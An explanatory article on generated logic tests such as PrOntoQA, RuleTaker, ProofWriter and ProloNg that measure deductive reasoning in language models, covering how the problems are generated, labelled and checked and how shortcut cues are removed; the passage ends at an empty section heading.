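# PrOntoQA and other generated logic tests of deductive reasoning in language models

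## What a generated logic test is and why researchers use one

A generated logic test is a set of reasoning problems that a computer program writes, usually in very plain English, along with the correct answers. Researchers use these tests to measure how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carry out deduction, which means drawing conclusions that must be true if the starting statements are. Saparov and He (2022) introduced the best-known test, PrOntoQA, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. The name is short for Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering, where an ontology is a set of categories and the "every A is a B" links between them.

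Their paper opens with a problem about a cat named Fae. Shortened a little, and with a sentence about cows added, it goes like this:

- Fae is a cat.
- All cats are carnivores.
- No carnivore is herbivorous.
- All carnivores are mammals.
- All mammals are vertebrates.
- All cows are herbivorous.
- True or false: Fae is not herbivorous.

The first two statements imply "Fae is a carnivore". This and "No carnivore is herbivorous" imply "Fae is not herbivorous". So the answer is True, and the proof doesn't use the last three statements.

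The six statements before the question are the premises, which the problem gives as true. They entail a conclusion if it must be true whenever all of them are. A proof shows this in a series of statements, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier statements by an accepted rule. PrOntoQA problems need only one rule, modus ponens. In symbols, it lets you infer g(a), "a is a g", from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), "everything that is an f is a g", and f(a), "a is an f". Each use of the rule is a hop, so the proof about Fae has two hops. A strict logician would split each hop into two steps (applying the general statement to Fae, then drawing the consequence), but Saparov and He count them as one.

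The rule works in only one direction, so we can't tell from "All cats are carnivores" and "Rex is a carnivore" whether Rex is a cat.

The sentence about cows is a distractor, a true but irrelevant statement that the generator adds to a problem. Without it, the word "herbivorous" would appear in only one premise, right after "no", and a model could pick the answer by matching words. "All carnivores are mammals" is also irrelevant, but it does apply to Fae. It leads to the valid deduction "Fae is a mammal", which doesn't help answer the question.

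A model's chain of thought is the lines it writes before its answer. Saparov and He put eight solved problems before each new one, with solutions written in short sentences such as "Fae is a carnivore", so that the model would continue in the same style.

### Unknown, false, and true in the world

Suppose the question had been whether Fae is nocturnal. None of the premises is relevant to that. Under the open-world assumption, the usual one in logic, the answer is "unknown". Under the closed-world assumption, the premises contain all the relevant facts, and whatever one cannot prove from them counts as false. UT Austin's *Closed World Assumption* gives the example of a company database. If it lists no employee over 80, it is probably safe to conclude that the company has none.

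Tests differ on whether they allow "unknown" as an answer. *QMFOL* (2026), which presents a newer generator, compares existing tests and lists only two that limit answers to "true" and "false", namely RuleTaker, an early generated test, and an extension of PrOntoQA. The original PrOntoQA mostly avoids the choice because its generator forms the question from either the conclusion of a proof or the denial of that conclusion, so a "false" answer always means that the premises rule the statement out. The choice still affects marking. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, ran PrOntoQA on a series of models and counted "cannot be determined" as "false", which gives a model that declines to answer about half marks.

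The answer to the Fae problem is True because the premises entail the statement, regardless of the facts about real cats. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound, in the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, if it is valid and its premises are actually true. *How to think step-by-step* (2024), a study of what happens inside a model as it works on PrOntoQA problems, includes a problem in which vertebrates are carnivores, carnivores are spicy, and Rex is a vertebrate. It follows that Rex is spicy, so the correct answer is True even though real animals aren't spicy. The argument is valid but unsound.

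Validity depends only on an argument's form, so an argument can be valid even if its statements are false. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of entailment that people often confuse. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the adjectives mean, but "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. Generated logic tests use the first kind, which gives them most of their advantages.

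### Why a program writes the problems

Researchers who collect reasoning questions from ordinary text need people to label them, and people are loose about what follows from what. For example, "Some students managed to pass the exam" strongly suggests that some failed, but it doesn't entail it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that if the labels record what typical readers accept, a model can score well by copying those readers' mistakes. A generator avoids this problem by producing the proof along with the question, so the answer is certain from the start. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) added a second check. They generated problems in Prolog, a programming language built on logic, and ran each one through a Prolog interpreter, an ordinary program that decides such questions exactly and took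 half a second on the largest problems.

A program can also write as many problems as anyone wants. This matters because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may well include a fixed test that has been on the internet for a while, along with its answers. McGinness and Baumgartner give this as a reason for using PrOntoQA, whose generator produces new problems on demand. When some systems scored nearly perfectly, the researchers looked for signs that the models had seen the test before, and ruled this out for all but one, Falcon3 10B. New problems protect against memorised answers, but not against practice on the same type of problem. Developers can now get plenty of such practice material, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator built specifically to train models on problems of this sort.

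Generated tests also let researchers control difficulty. Saparov and He could vary three things independently: the number of hops (one, three or five), the order of the links (the same as in the proof or reversed), and the kind of categories used. They generated 400 problems for each combination they tried. If accuracy falls when only the number of hops increases, the extra hops are the likely cause. The generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* has other settings, such as the number of candidate conclusions the model has to choose among. Difficulty is much harder to control with exam or textbook questions, because those that need more steps usually also differ in topic, length and wording.

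By default, PrOntoQA uses invented nouns for its categories, so a model reads that wumpuses are shumpuses and that Max is a wumpus, and cannot have learned either fact beforehand. The adjectives are ordinary, so wumpuses may be opaque, or not red. Saparov and He also generated problems with real categories, correctly arranged in some and scrambled in others, where a premise might be "All mammals are cats". The strongest model they tested, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, did much better on the correctly arranged real categories than on the invented or scrambled ones, and its performance on them did not drop when the problems went from three hops to five. They think the model was using what it already knew to skip hops. This is quite good evidence that a test with real categories measures some mixture of reasoning and recall. Al-Negheimish and colleagues dropped English altogether, partly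 to avoid ambiguity and partly because the content of a sentence can distract a model from its logical form.

Finally, a program can check each line of a model's reasoning. The sentences in a PrOntoQA problem come from a small grammar, so a parser can turn "Fae is a carnivore" back into carnivore(fae), and the program can test whether that follows from the premises and earlier lines. This is easy when the model keeps to the sentence patterns in the solved examples, and much harder when it doesn't.

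Generated tests have drawbacks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe their language as rather inauthentic, citing sentences like "Big people are rough" from tests in the RuleTaker family. They also object to tests that standard software can solve, because a model might write a bit of code and let the software do the reasoning. PrOntoQA problems are certainly of that kind. Z3, a widely used solver, took between one and ten milliseconds on each one that McGinness and Baumgartner gave it. The objection seems right for a model that can run code, but it matters less for a model that has to work in text. In that case the simplicity of the problems is useful, because if a model fails on a problem that needs one rule and no outside knowledge, there are few possible explanations for the failure.

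### The contrast with a maths word problem

The more familiar way to measure reasoning in language models is to set maths problems and compare the final number with the answer key. This is easy to do and works on hard problems, but a model can reach the right number through wrong work. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of reducing 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the correct value, 1/4.

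Models reach the right answer through flawed working much more often on harder problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts mark the first error, if any, in solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 18.8% for the competition problems of MATH, and 51.8% for the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. A right final answer was therefore a decent guide to the working on simple word problems, but not on olympiad problems.

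Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them this way, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them this way. These figures are not general rates, because Mang and colleagues chose the questions to provoke such reasoning.

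Some of these right answers probably come from memory. Mang and colleagues also had their small model answer without writing out any steps, and looked at its 64 most likely attempts. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. Many of these problems were competition questions that the model solved less than a fifth of the time when it wrote out its steps and had a single try.

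Checking the working of a maths solution by hand is slow and uncertain. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training, still had to give them reference solutions, and discarded about 30% of the items, mainly because too few annotators agreed on where the error was. Checking is difficult partly because maths problems leave out most of their premises. As Arkoudas and Batzoglou note, a question about the area of a rectangular field does not include the definition of a rectangle or the formula for its area, so strictly speaking the text does not entail the answer. Whoever marks the work has to decide what the solver was entitled to assume, whereas a PrOntoQA problem states every premise.

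The advantage of a logic test is that a program can check the model's working. A true-or-false label is worse than a numerical answer, because guessing gets half of the labels right. A logic test that scored only the labels would therefore have the same weakness as the maths test, to a greater degree.

### The questions behind the tests

A generated logic test can check whether a model applies an implication correctly every time. Anyone who understands "all cats are carnivores" can apply it to Fae or any other cat, and can do the same with a rule about wumpuses. An interpreter applies a rule the same way at the twentieth hop as at the first. Al-Negheimish and colleagues argue that following a proof is an algorithm, and that a model that had learned it should keep working at greater depths than earlier tests covered. Small error rates also compound over long proofs. If a model gets each hop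 right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a twenty-hop proof without error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per hop, the figure is 36%. McGinness and Baumgartner found that GPT-4, the best of their 2023 models, got 83% of short PrOntoQA problems right with a plain prompt, and that the best 2025 models were nearly perfect on them. But most of the 2026 models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested were near chance on Prolog proofs more than ten steps deep.

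The other question is what happens to a long deduction after one mistake. The multiplication above assumes that a single wrong step ruins the proof, but the model may recover. For example, a model might go from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" and then "Fae is a vertebrate", where it has no links left to follow. It can return to "carnivore" and take the other link, or it can make something up. Saparov and He observed both in 2022.

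In a maths solution, the lines after an error are hard to judge. If a step gives x = 2 where it should give x = 3, the algebra that follows may be correct but use the wrong number, which is why Zheng and colleagues had annotators mark only the earliest error. In a generated proof, a program can check whether each later line follows from the premises or only from the mistake. Researchers can then tell whether a model made one false step and reasoned correctly from it, or stopped reasoning correctly altogether.

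## Generating a problem whose answer is certain

PrOntoQA's generator builds a proof first and then writes the question that the proof answers, so it never has to solve the question. The answer label can be wrong only if the program has a bug or the premises contradict each other. Other tests use different methods to make their answers certain, and the method affects which rules, sentences and proof lengths a test can have.

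### The four stages of PrOntoQA

The problem about Fae shows how the four stages that Saparov and He describe fit together.

The program first samples an ontology by drawing a chain of categories, giving some of them a property, and storing everything as formulas. Fae's chain runs from cat to carnivore, mammal, vertebrate and animal. Carnivores are not herbivorous, mammals are warm-blooded, and animals are multicellular. The link from cat to carnivore is stored as ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)), and the property of carnivores as ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)), where ¬ means "not". Randomly drawn chains have between three and ten categories. To keep the problems simple, Saparov and He rule out branches, so each category has at most one other directly above it and one directly below it. Each problem also has exactly one proof.

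In the second stage, the program walks up the chain to make a proof. It picks a starting category at random, names an individual, and records that the individual belongs to that category, as in cat(fae). Each move is one hop, and the walk stops after the number of hops the researcher asked for. It can end on a category or a property. With two hops, Fae's walk goes from cat(fae) to carnivore(fae) to ¬herbivorous(fae). It could also have ended on mammal(fae), and the question would then have been whether Fae is a mammal.

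The third stage turns the ontology into sentences. A small grammar provides a few interchangeable patterns for each link, such as "All cats are carnivores" and "Every cat is a carnivore", and similar ones for each property. The program writes out the whole ontology, including the parts the proof doesn't need. In the Fae example, this gives seven general statements and the fact that Fae is a cat, and the proof uses three of these eight premises. The program also inserts, at a random place, one distractor about a category outside the chain.

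The fourth stage turns the proof into a question, a chain of thought and a label. The last line of the proof becomes "Fae is not herbivorous". The program asks about either this statement or its denial, with equal probability, and sets the label to match. The chain of thought has one sentence for each step. Restating a premise counts as a step, so the chain begins "Fae is a cat", "Cats are carnivores", "Fae is a carnivore", and continues to the conclusion.

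### Hops, order and categories

One problem in Saparov and He's paper has five hops, invented categories, and premises in reverse order. Its chain has nine categories, from jompus at the bottom to numpus at the top. Alex is a zumpus, the third category from the bottom, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The proof goes through tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus to the rule that dumpuses are not hot, so the answer is False. The premises about jompuses and rompuses don't apply to Alex, because those categories are below zumpus. The premises about vumpuses and numpuses do apply, but the proof doesn't need them because it leaves the chain at dumpus, below both.

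The number of hops controls difficulty most directly, and the order of the sentences has a subtler effect. Alex's problem lists its eighteen premises from the top of the chain to the bottom. The proof uses the twelfth, ninth, seventh, fifth and fourth as its five rules, in that order, so a reader has to keep going back. Listing the premises from bottom to top would put the rules in the order the proof uses them. InstructGPT became more sensitive to the order as the proofs got longer, and its accuracy fell to chance on five-hop problems with the rules in reverse order. Testing only in the easier order would have overestimated the model. Later generators usually shuffle the premises.

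The third setting is the type of category. The program arranges scrambled real categories by the same random process it uses for invented ones, so it almost certainly produces false premises. The correctly arranged real categories come from only three ontologies that Saparov and He wrote by hand. They offer much less variety, and a model sees the same few facts about animals repeatedly, which matters for interpreting the higher scores on these categories.

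With 400 problems for each combination of these settings, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about five percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between settings could easily be due to chance.

### Deducing everything: RuleTaker

PrOntoQA starts from one proof, whereas RuleTaker, which came out two years earlier, starts from a random set of facts and rules and deduces everything that follows from them. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced RuleTaker in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* to test whether a neural network could learn to apply rules written in English without first translating them into logic.

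Each RuleTaker problem has up to sixteen facts and nine rules, which the generator makes at random from small pools of names and attributes. In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. A program applies every rule to every fact, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Because there are only a few individuals and attributes, this process always ends, with a complete list of true statements and their proofs. In the example, the list includes "Bob is green" at depth two, because its proof uses two rules. A fact stated in the problem has depth zero.

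The generator then picks a question with the answer True at each depth, up to five in the hardest set. For questions with the answer False, it negates conclusions or picks statements that the rules don't support, such as "Bob is kind". It also negates half of the unsupported statements, so "Bob is not kind" has the answer True. This gives equal numbers of true and false answers.

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on tens of thousands of these questions, whereas Saparov and He later prompted a model with a few examples. Clark and colleagues report that the trained model got 99% of new questions right. It also scored above 95% on proofs longer than those in its training. For example, a version trained on proofs of up to three steps got 97.6% on five-step questions. Training on at least three steps seems to have been important, because a version trained on at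 most two got only 37.2%, which is worse than guessing. The version trained only on facts in the text got 11.2%, because it had learned to answer False to anything the text didn't state, and most of the questions with long proofs were true.

These results were striking in 2020, but Clark and colleagues left open whether the model was really reasoning. They ran a test that requires recorded proofs. For each true statement, they deleted premises one at a time. If every proof of the statement needs the deleted premise, the answer should change to False. The model changed its answer in 81% of these cases, so it had learned something close to the procedure, but it still answered True in the rest.

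Clark and colleagues also tested the models on hand-written rules about electrical circuits. On the largest set, the model trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, while the one trained on problems of at most one step scored 97.5%. Almost all of the deeper models' failures were on a type of question that the generator had rarely produced, which Clark and colleagues think may be the cause. A generator can write 100,000 questions and still leave out a whole type, and researchers may not notice until they test the model on problems from another source.

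### Open or closed: how ProofWriter repaired the labels

RuleTaker assumes a closed world, which gives every question a definite answer. Under this assumption, a "not" condition in a rule is met whenever the program fails to prove the statement after "not", a convention that logicians call negation as failure.

Negation as failure can leave a problem without a single right answer. Suppose the only rules are "If Bob is not red then Bob is blue" and "If Bob is not blue then Bob is red". If nothing else is known about Bob, he could be blue because he isn't red, or red because he isn't blue, and both outcomes fit the rules. A generator can avoid this by rejecting any set of rules in which a statement depends on its own absence. RuleTaker's generator checked for this, but the check had a bug.

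*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) reports that a few ambiguous problems had got through, along with two other kinds of error. Some problems stated negative facts such as "Bob is not red", which are redundant in a closed world and which the formal rules of the language forbid. Others had rules like "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", where the answer depends on who else exists. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the problems without these errors. The errors show that the certainty of an answer depends on the program that produced it.

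They also made an open-world version, in which a negative fact has to be stated or derived and "Unknown" is a third possible answer. This is closer to how people reason from a text, and it can be used to test whether a model can tell "false" from "can't say". However, the designer has to balance three answers instead of two at every depth.

ProofWriter's published data is balanced overall but not at each depth. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, found that "Unknown" is the answer to 69% of the questions at depth zero but only 3% at depth five. An unprovable statement has no proof to measure, so its depth is that of the deepest failed search, and few searches get far before failing. A model that always answered "Unknown" would therefore score 69% at depth zero and 3% at depth five, which would look like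 difficulty with long proofs. Huang and colleagues fixed this by drawing equal numbers of each answer at each depth, so guessing scores 33.3% throughout.

ProofWriter also records every proof of every answer. Its generator lets rules connect in any way, so some five-step questions have more than 3,000 proofs. Tafjord and colleagues used these records to score proofs as well as answers, counting a proof as correct only if it exactly matched a gold proof. They trained one model on problems of up to three steps to write the answer and the whole proof at once. On five-step problems in the closed-world version, it got 72.9% of the answers right but only 27.4% of the proofs. Another model, which wrote one deduction at a time and added each to the premises before writing the next, got 98.9% of the answers and 87.8% of the proofs right.

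### More rules than modus ponens

Saparov and He used only modus ponens, partly to keep the problems within reach of the models of 2022 and partly because it is easy to chain into a proof of any length. It is only a small part of deduction, though. PrOntoQA-OOD extends the test to six rules and to proofs that combine them. The letters stand for "out of demonstration", and a demonstration is a solved example in the prompt. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, list the rules, which work like this:

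- Modus ponens, also called implication elimination.
- Conjunction introduction: "Fae is a cat" and "Fae is grey" give "Fae is a cat and grey".
- Conjunction elimination: "Fae is a cat and grey" gives "Fae is grey".
- Disjunction introduction: "Fae is a cat" gives "Fae is a cat or a dog".
- Disjunction elimination, or proof by cases: if Fae is a cat or a dog, all cats are mammals, and all dogs are mammals, then Fae is a mammal.
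- Proof by contradiction: if the assumption that Fae is a dog leads to a contradiction, then Fae is not a dog.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) includes a problem of this kind. Polly is a brimpus, and the task is to prove that Polly is a wumpus or an impus or a rompus. One premise is that brimpuses are grimpuses, numpuses and dumpuses, so Polly is all three and, by conjunction elimination, a grimpus. Each grimpus is a zumpus and each zumpus is an impus, so Polly is an impus by two uses of modus ponens. Disjunction introduction then gives the statement to prove, which holds even though nothing in the problem makes Polly a wumpus or a rompus.

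The task here is to prove a statement, so a model can't get half marks by guessing between True and False, but someone has to check the proof. *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (2025) turned the problems back into true-or-false questions. It used the published scripts, which let a user choose the rule, the order of the premises, the distractors, the type of category and the range of hops, to generate problems of one to five hops, some with modus ponens alone and some with a mixture of rules.

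Because researchers choose which deduction rules a generated problem requires, they can find out which rules are hard for models. Hsiao and Dutta tested 23 open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Performance on proof by cases jumped between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and on proof by contradiction between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. A test with only modus ponens would not have shown this difference.

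More deduction rules also make generation harder. With disjunction introduction, "Fae is a cat" gives "Fae is a cat or a dog", then "Fae is a cat or a dog or a fish", and so on without end. Unlike RuleTaker's program, a generator that uses this rule can't deduce everything that follows, so its designer has to build the proof first or limit the form of the conclusions.

### Who writes the sentences

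A template keeps the English tied to the logic because it turns each formula into one of a few fixed sentences. But the sentences are dull and can still be ambiguous. One of PrOntoQA's patterns gives "Every carnivore is not herbivorous". The intended meaning is that no carnivore is herbivorous, but in everyday English the sentence can also mean that not every carnivore is. On that reading, one couldn't tell whether Fae is herbivorous. The solved examples in the prompt probably make the intended meaning clear to a model, since they use the sentence that way.

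Clark and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rephrase RuleTaker's facts and rules in more natural sentences, and a program checked that each new version mentioned the right attributes and no others. A model trained only on templates got 66.6% on the rephrased problems, and 98.8% after training on rephrased problems too. Some of the gain may come from learning the crowdworkers' habits. In one problem, Charlie "has green teeth and rough skin", which stands for "Charlie is green" and "Charlie is rough". Someone with green teeth isn't necessarily green, so the answer no longer strictly follows from the text, even though the generator labels it as entailed.

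A language model is cheaper than crowdworkers and can write about any topic. In *QMFOL*, a program makes the logical structure. It starts with a chain of rules, then adds conditions with "and" or outcomes with "or", so a researcher can set the length and width separately. DeepSeek-V3.2 then picks a meaning for each symbol and writes the sentences. With the topic "university", for example, one rule says that students who have passed an exam and are taking a certain course can graduate. The same model translates the English back into logic, and Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, works out the answer. If the answer doesn't match the original label, the model rewrites the problem.

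This check catches only some mistranslations, because it compares only the final answers. It also can't detect when the meanings of the words are related in ways the premises don't state. One mathematics problem has the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and the conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of two). The label is "Unknown", because nothing in the premises connects multiples of 2 to Mersenne numbers. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "True", because Mersenne numbers are odd. *QMFOL* correctly counts this as an error under the test's rules, since the model used outside knowledge. But the instructions for writing the problems require the words' meanings to be independent, and these aren't. Invented words like "wumpus" don't have this problem.

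### Building a program backwards from the question

Al-Negheimish and colleagues write their test, ProloNg, in Prolog code instead of English sentences. The rule `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).` means that p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X, in that order, and s holds of X. Such rules are unambiguous and can easily swap the order of the objects, which is clumsy to express in English. The interpreter that checks the answer also reads the same text as the model. In an English test, a solver checks the formulas, so it cannot detect a mistake in turning them into sentences.

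The generator takes a target statement to prove and a depth, then works down from the target to the facts. At depth zero, it adds the target to the program as a fact. At any greater depth, it invents new statements, adds a rule saying that together they imply the target, and then does the same for each new statement with a smaller depth. One of them always gets a depth one less than the target's, so at least one branch has the full length. The others get a random depth below that. Most rules have about two conditions, because the program would otherwise grow too fast.

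Here is a small program of depth two for the target p(o1,o2), where o1 and o2 are objects:

```
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).
q(X,Y) :- r(Y).
s(o1).
r(o1).
```

To prove p(o1,o2), one needs q(o2,o1) and s(o1). The program states s(o1), and q(o2,o1) follows from r(o1), which it also states.

The generator then makes a matching statement that can't be proved. It copies the facts for a second pair of objects, o3 and o4, which gives s(o3) and r(o3). It then changes one object in one of the copied facts, so that r(o3) might become r(o5). Now p(o3,o4) is unprovable, because q(o4,o3) needs r(o3). Both sets of facts go into the same program in random order, and the model gets two separate questions about it, one with the answer "provable" and one with "not provable". The two questions have the same rules and length, and the facts they depend on differ only in object names and that one change. This is also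 a closed-world test, since the question is whether the program proves the statement.

A ProloNg proof is a tree in which every condition has to hold. Each symbol has only one rule, and every rule in the program is part of the proof, so no rule leads away from the answer. A PrOntoQA proof is a single path, but at most of its steps there is also a rule that leads away from the answer. A model can therefore fail PrOntoQA by following the wrong rule, whereas it fails ProloNg by losing track of where it is in the proof.

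The full test has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, with two questions per program, for a total of 2,400 questions. The median program length grows from 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the effect of depth from that of length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues also made a version that asks about statements at several depths within the same program. In the small example, this version would ask about q(o2,o1) as well as p(o1,o2). ProloNg leaves out negation and rules that refer back to themselves, so it covers only a simple part of Prolog.

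### Checking the labels and comparing the tests

RuleTaker's bug suggests that labels are worth checking a second time, even when the generator should get them right by design. The check should be independent of the generator, because a program that checks its own work may repeat its mistake. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) presents two separate implementations of RuleTaker's language, which use different kinds of solver, and compares their answers with the open-world labels. It also shows that RuleTaker's rules can encode any problem in a hard class called 3SAT, so no known method is fast on every possible set of rules. In practice, solvers are very fast on problems of the size given to language models.

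| Test | Rules of inference | Possible answers | Wording | How the answer is fixed | Longest proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker (2020) | If-then rules with "and" and "not" | True, False | Templates, some paraphrases by people | A program deduces everything | 5 steps |
| ProofWriter (2020) | Same as RuleTaker | True, False, and Unknown in the open-world version | Same as RuleTaker | Same, with repairs and all proofs on record | 5 steps |
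| PrOntoQA (2022) | Modus ponens | True, False | Templates | The proof comes first | 5 hops |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | Six rules, alone or combined | A proof | Templates | A gold proof comes with each problem | About 5 hops |
| QMFOL (2026) | Rules with "and", "or" and "not" | True, False, Unknown | A language model | An algorithm, then a theorem prover | 20 steps |
| ProloNg (2026) | Prolog rules with "and" | Provable, not provable | Code | Built backwards, then a Prolog interpreter | 22 steps |

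### Taking PrOntoQA past five hops

Saparov and He acknowledge that their test covers only modus ponens, proofs of at most five hops, and very simple sentences. They also point out that mathematical proofs have many more possible steps at each point, so success on PrOntoQA wouldn't show that a model can plan a mathematical proof.

The limit of five hops comes partly from the program. Huang and colleagues, who include Saparov, explain that the released generator has only 17 category names. A chain of all 17 would have 16 links, but the generator instead draws a random ontology and takes a random walk from a random point in it, so most of the names don't end up in the proof. In practice the walks stop at four or five hops.

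For a proof of k hops, Huang and colleagues generate a chain of exactly k+1 categories and make the program follow the one proof of the right length. They expand the vocabulary to 624 category names and 274 adjectives, but keep the original code's grammar, distractors and way of negating questions. Their set has 500 problems at each of eight lengths, from 1 hop to 64, with equal numbers of true and false answers. These problems also have fewer unused categories. The proof in Alex's problem left four unused, two above and two below, while a chain of k+1 categories has at most one to spare, which leaves fewer ways to overshoot the goal.

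A separate solver then checks that each problem has the right label, a proof of exactly k hops, premises that don't contradict each other, and a distractor with the right sign. In Alex's problem, dumpuses are not hot and the distractor says that yumpuses are. If it said that yumpuses are not hot, the label would still be correct, but the distractor would be useless.

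## Closing off ways to answer without the intended reasoning

A correctly labeled generated problem can still contain a shortcut, which is any feature that lets a model answer without the intended reasoning. Checking the labels therefore doesn't reveal shortcuts. Some are in the wording, for example when a "not" in the question usually means that the answer is False. Others are in the logic, when the premises allow a proof that is shorter than the intended one or otherwise different from it.

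### Matching a word

Saparov and He also tested InstructGPT on PrOntoQA without distractors, and it got almost all the labels right. It could do this by matching words, since the queried property then appears in exactly one general statement, with or without "not".

Adding a distractor sentence makes it harder to answer by matching words. If the question is whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, and the premises include "Every mammal is a vertebrate", the distractor might be "Every insect is not a vertebrate". The model then has to work out which of the two applies to Sally. InstructGPT's accuracy was near perfect without distractors but at chance on the hardest problems with them, which suggests that much of the near-perfect score came from matching words.

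A weaker cue remains. In Alex's problem, the distractor's category, yumpus, appears in only one sentence, while dumpus, the category that matters, appears in three. A model could ignore any rule about a category that appears nowhere else. InstructGPT evidently didn't do this, but a model trained on thousands of these problems might learn to. Linking the distractor's category to a few others would remove this cue.

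### Learning the generator's statistics

A single sentence could remove the word-matching cue because the cue came from one sentence pattern. Other cues come from the problem as a whole and are much harder to remove. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied these cues in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using BERT, the model RoBERTa is based on. Their problems list facts such as "Alice is smart" and rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and ask whether an adjective is true of Alice. The proofs take at most six steps.

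BERT can solve these problems. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that each layer performed one round of deduction, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. They wanted to know whether BERT would learn such a method from examples.

They wrote two generators. One picks facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives are true. The other first decides which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that agree with this. Either can produce any problem of the permitted size, so a model that had learned to reason should do equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on several hundred thousand problems and got these accuracies (in percent):

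| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Labels first, slightly changed | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

The model did well on new problems from the generator it had trained on and badly on problems from the other one. Training on both helped, but a small change to the labels-first generator brought accuracy on six-step problems back down to 55%.

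A problem's size hints at its answer. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer True. In the rules-first data, the answer was True for about half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. To remove this cue, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems and, at each number of rules up to 80, discarded the surplus of whichever answer was more common. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced data, so it had been using the number of rules. A new model trained on balanced problems got 68.1% on six-step problems from the labels-first generator, which is better than the original model's 57.3% but still poor.

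Balancing several cues at once soon requires generating too many problems. If a share p of the problems with some feature are True, with p above one half, balancing keeps all the False problems and an equal number of True ones, which together make up 2(1 − p) of the total. The generator then has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems to end up with the same number. In the rules-first data, 90.8% of problems with 15 facts are True, so this factor is more than five. Among those that also have rules of a certain average length, 97.5% are True and the factor is 20. Also requiring exactly 58 rules raises the share to 99.1% and the factor to about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that balancing cannot remove all such cues from training data.

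A high score is hard to interpret when the model trained on examples from the same generator. RuleTaker's models, for example, handled longer proofs than those they trained on, but the same program generated both. A model that sees only a few solved examples in its prompt has far less chance to learn a generator's statistics, though it can still use a simple cue, as InstructGPT did after eight examples.

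*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) takes a less demanding approach to the same two generators. It edits problems into pairs that look nearly the same but have opposite answers. To make a provable statement unprovable, the program deletes rules or facts until the proof fails, then adds others to replace them. To make an unprovable statement provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. In the rules-first data, the edited problems reduced the correlation between a True answer and the number of times the queried word appears from 0.43 to 0.08, and the correlation between a True answer and the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02.

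Vompa and Tammet also noticed a cue in the way Zhang and colleagues had balanced depth. As in ProofWriter, the depth of an unprovable statement was the depth of the failed search for a proof, which in this case ran backwards from the question. Even among problems of equal backward depth, forward deduction from the facts usually ran out early in the unprovable ones, so a model could guess the answer from how much there was to deduce. Vompa and Tammet instead balanced unprovable problems by the number of rounds of forward deduction until nothing new can be deduced.

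Vompa and Tammet trained small models on rules-first problems and tested them on labels-first ones. When the models answered directly, without a chain of thought, the edited pairs added seven to nine percentage points if training had also taught the models to write out the steps. Otherwise, the benefit was mostly unclear. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depended on cues may have nothing easy left to learn from once the cues are gone. They also say that their method leaves some of the more complicated cues in place.

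### Negation and the last mention

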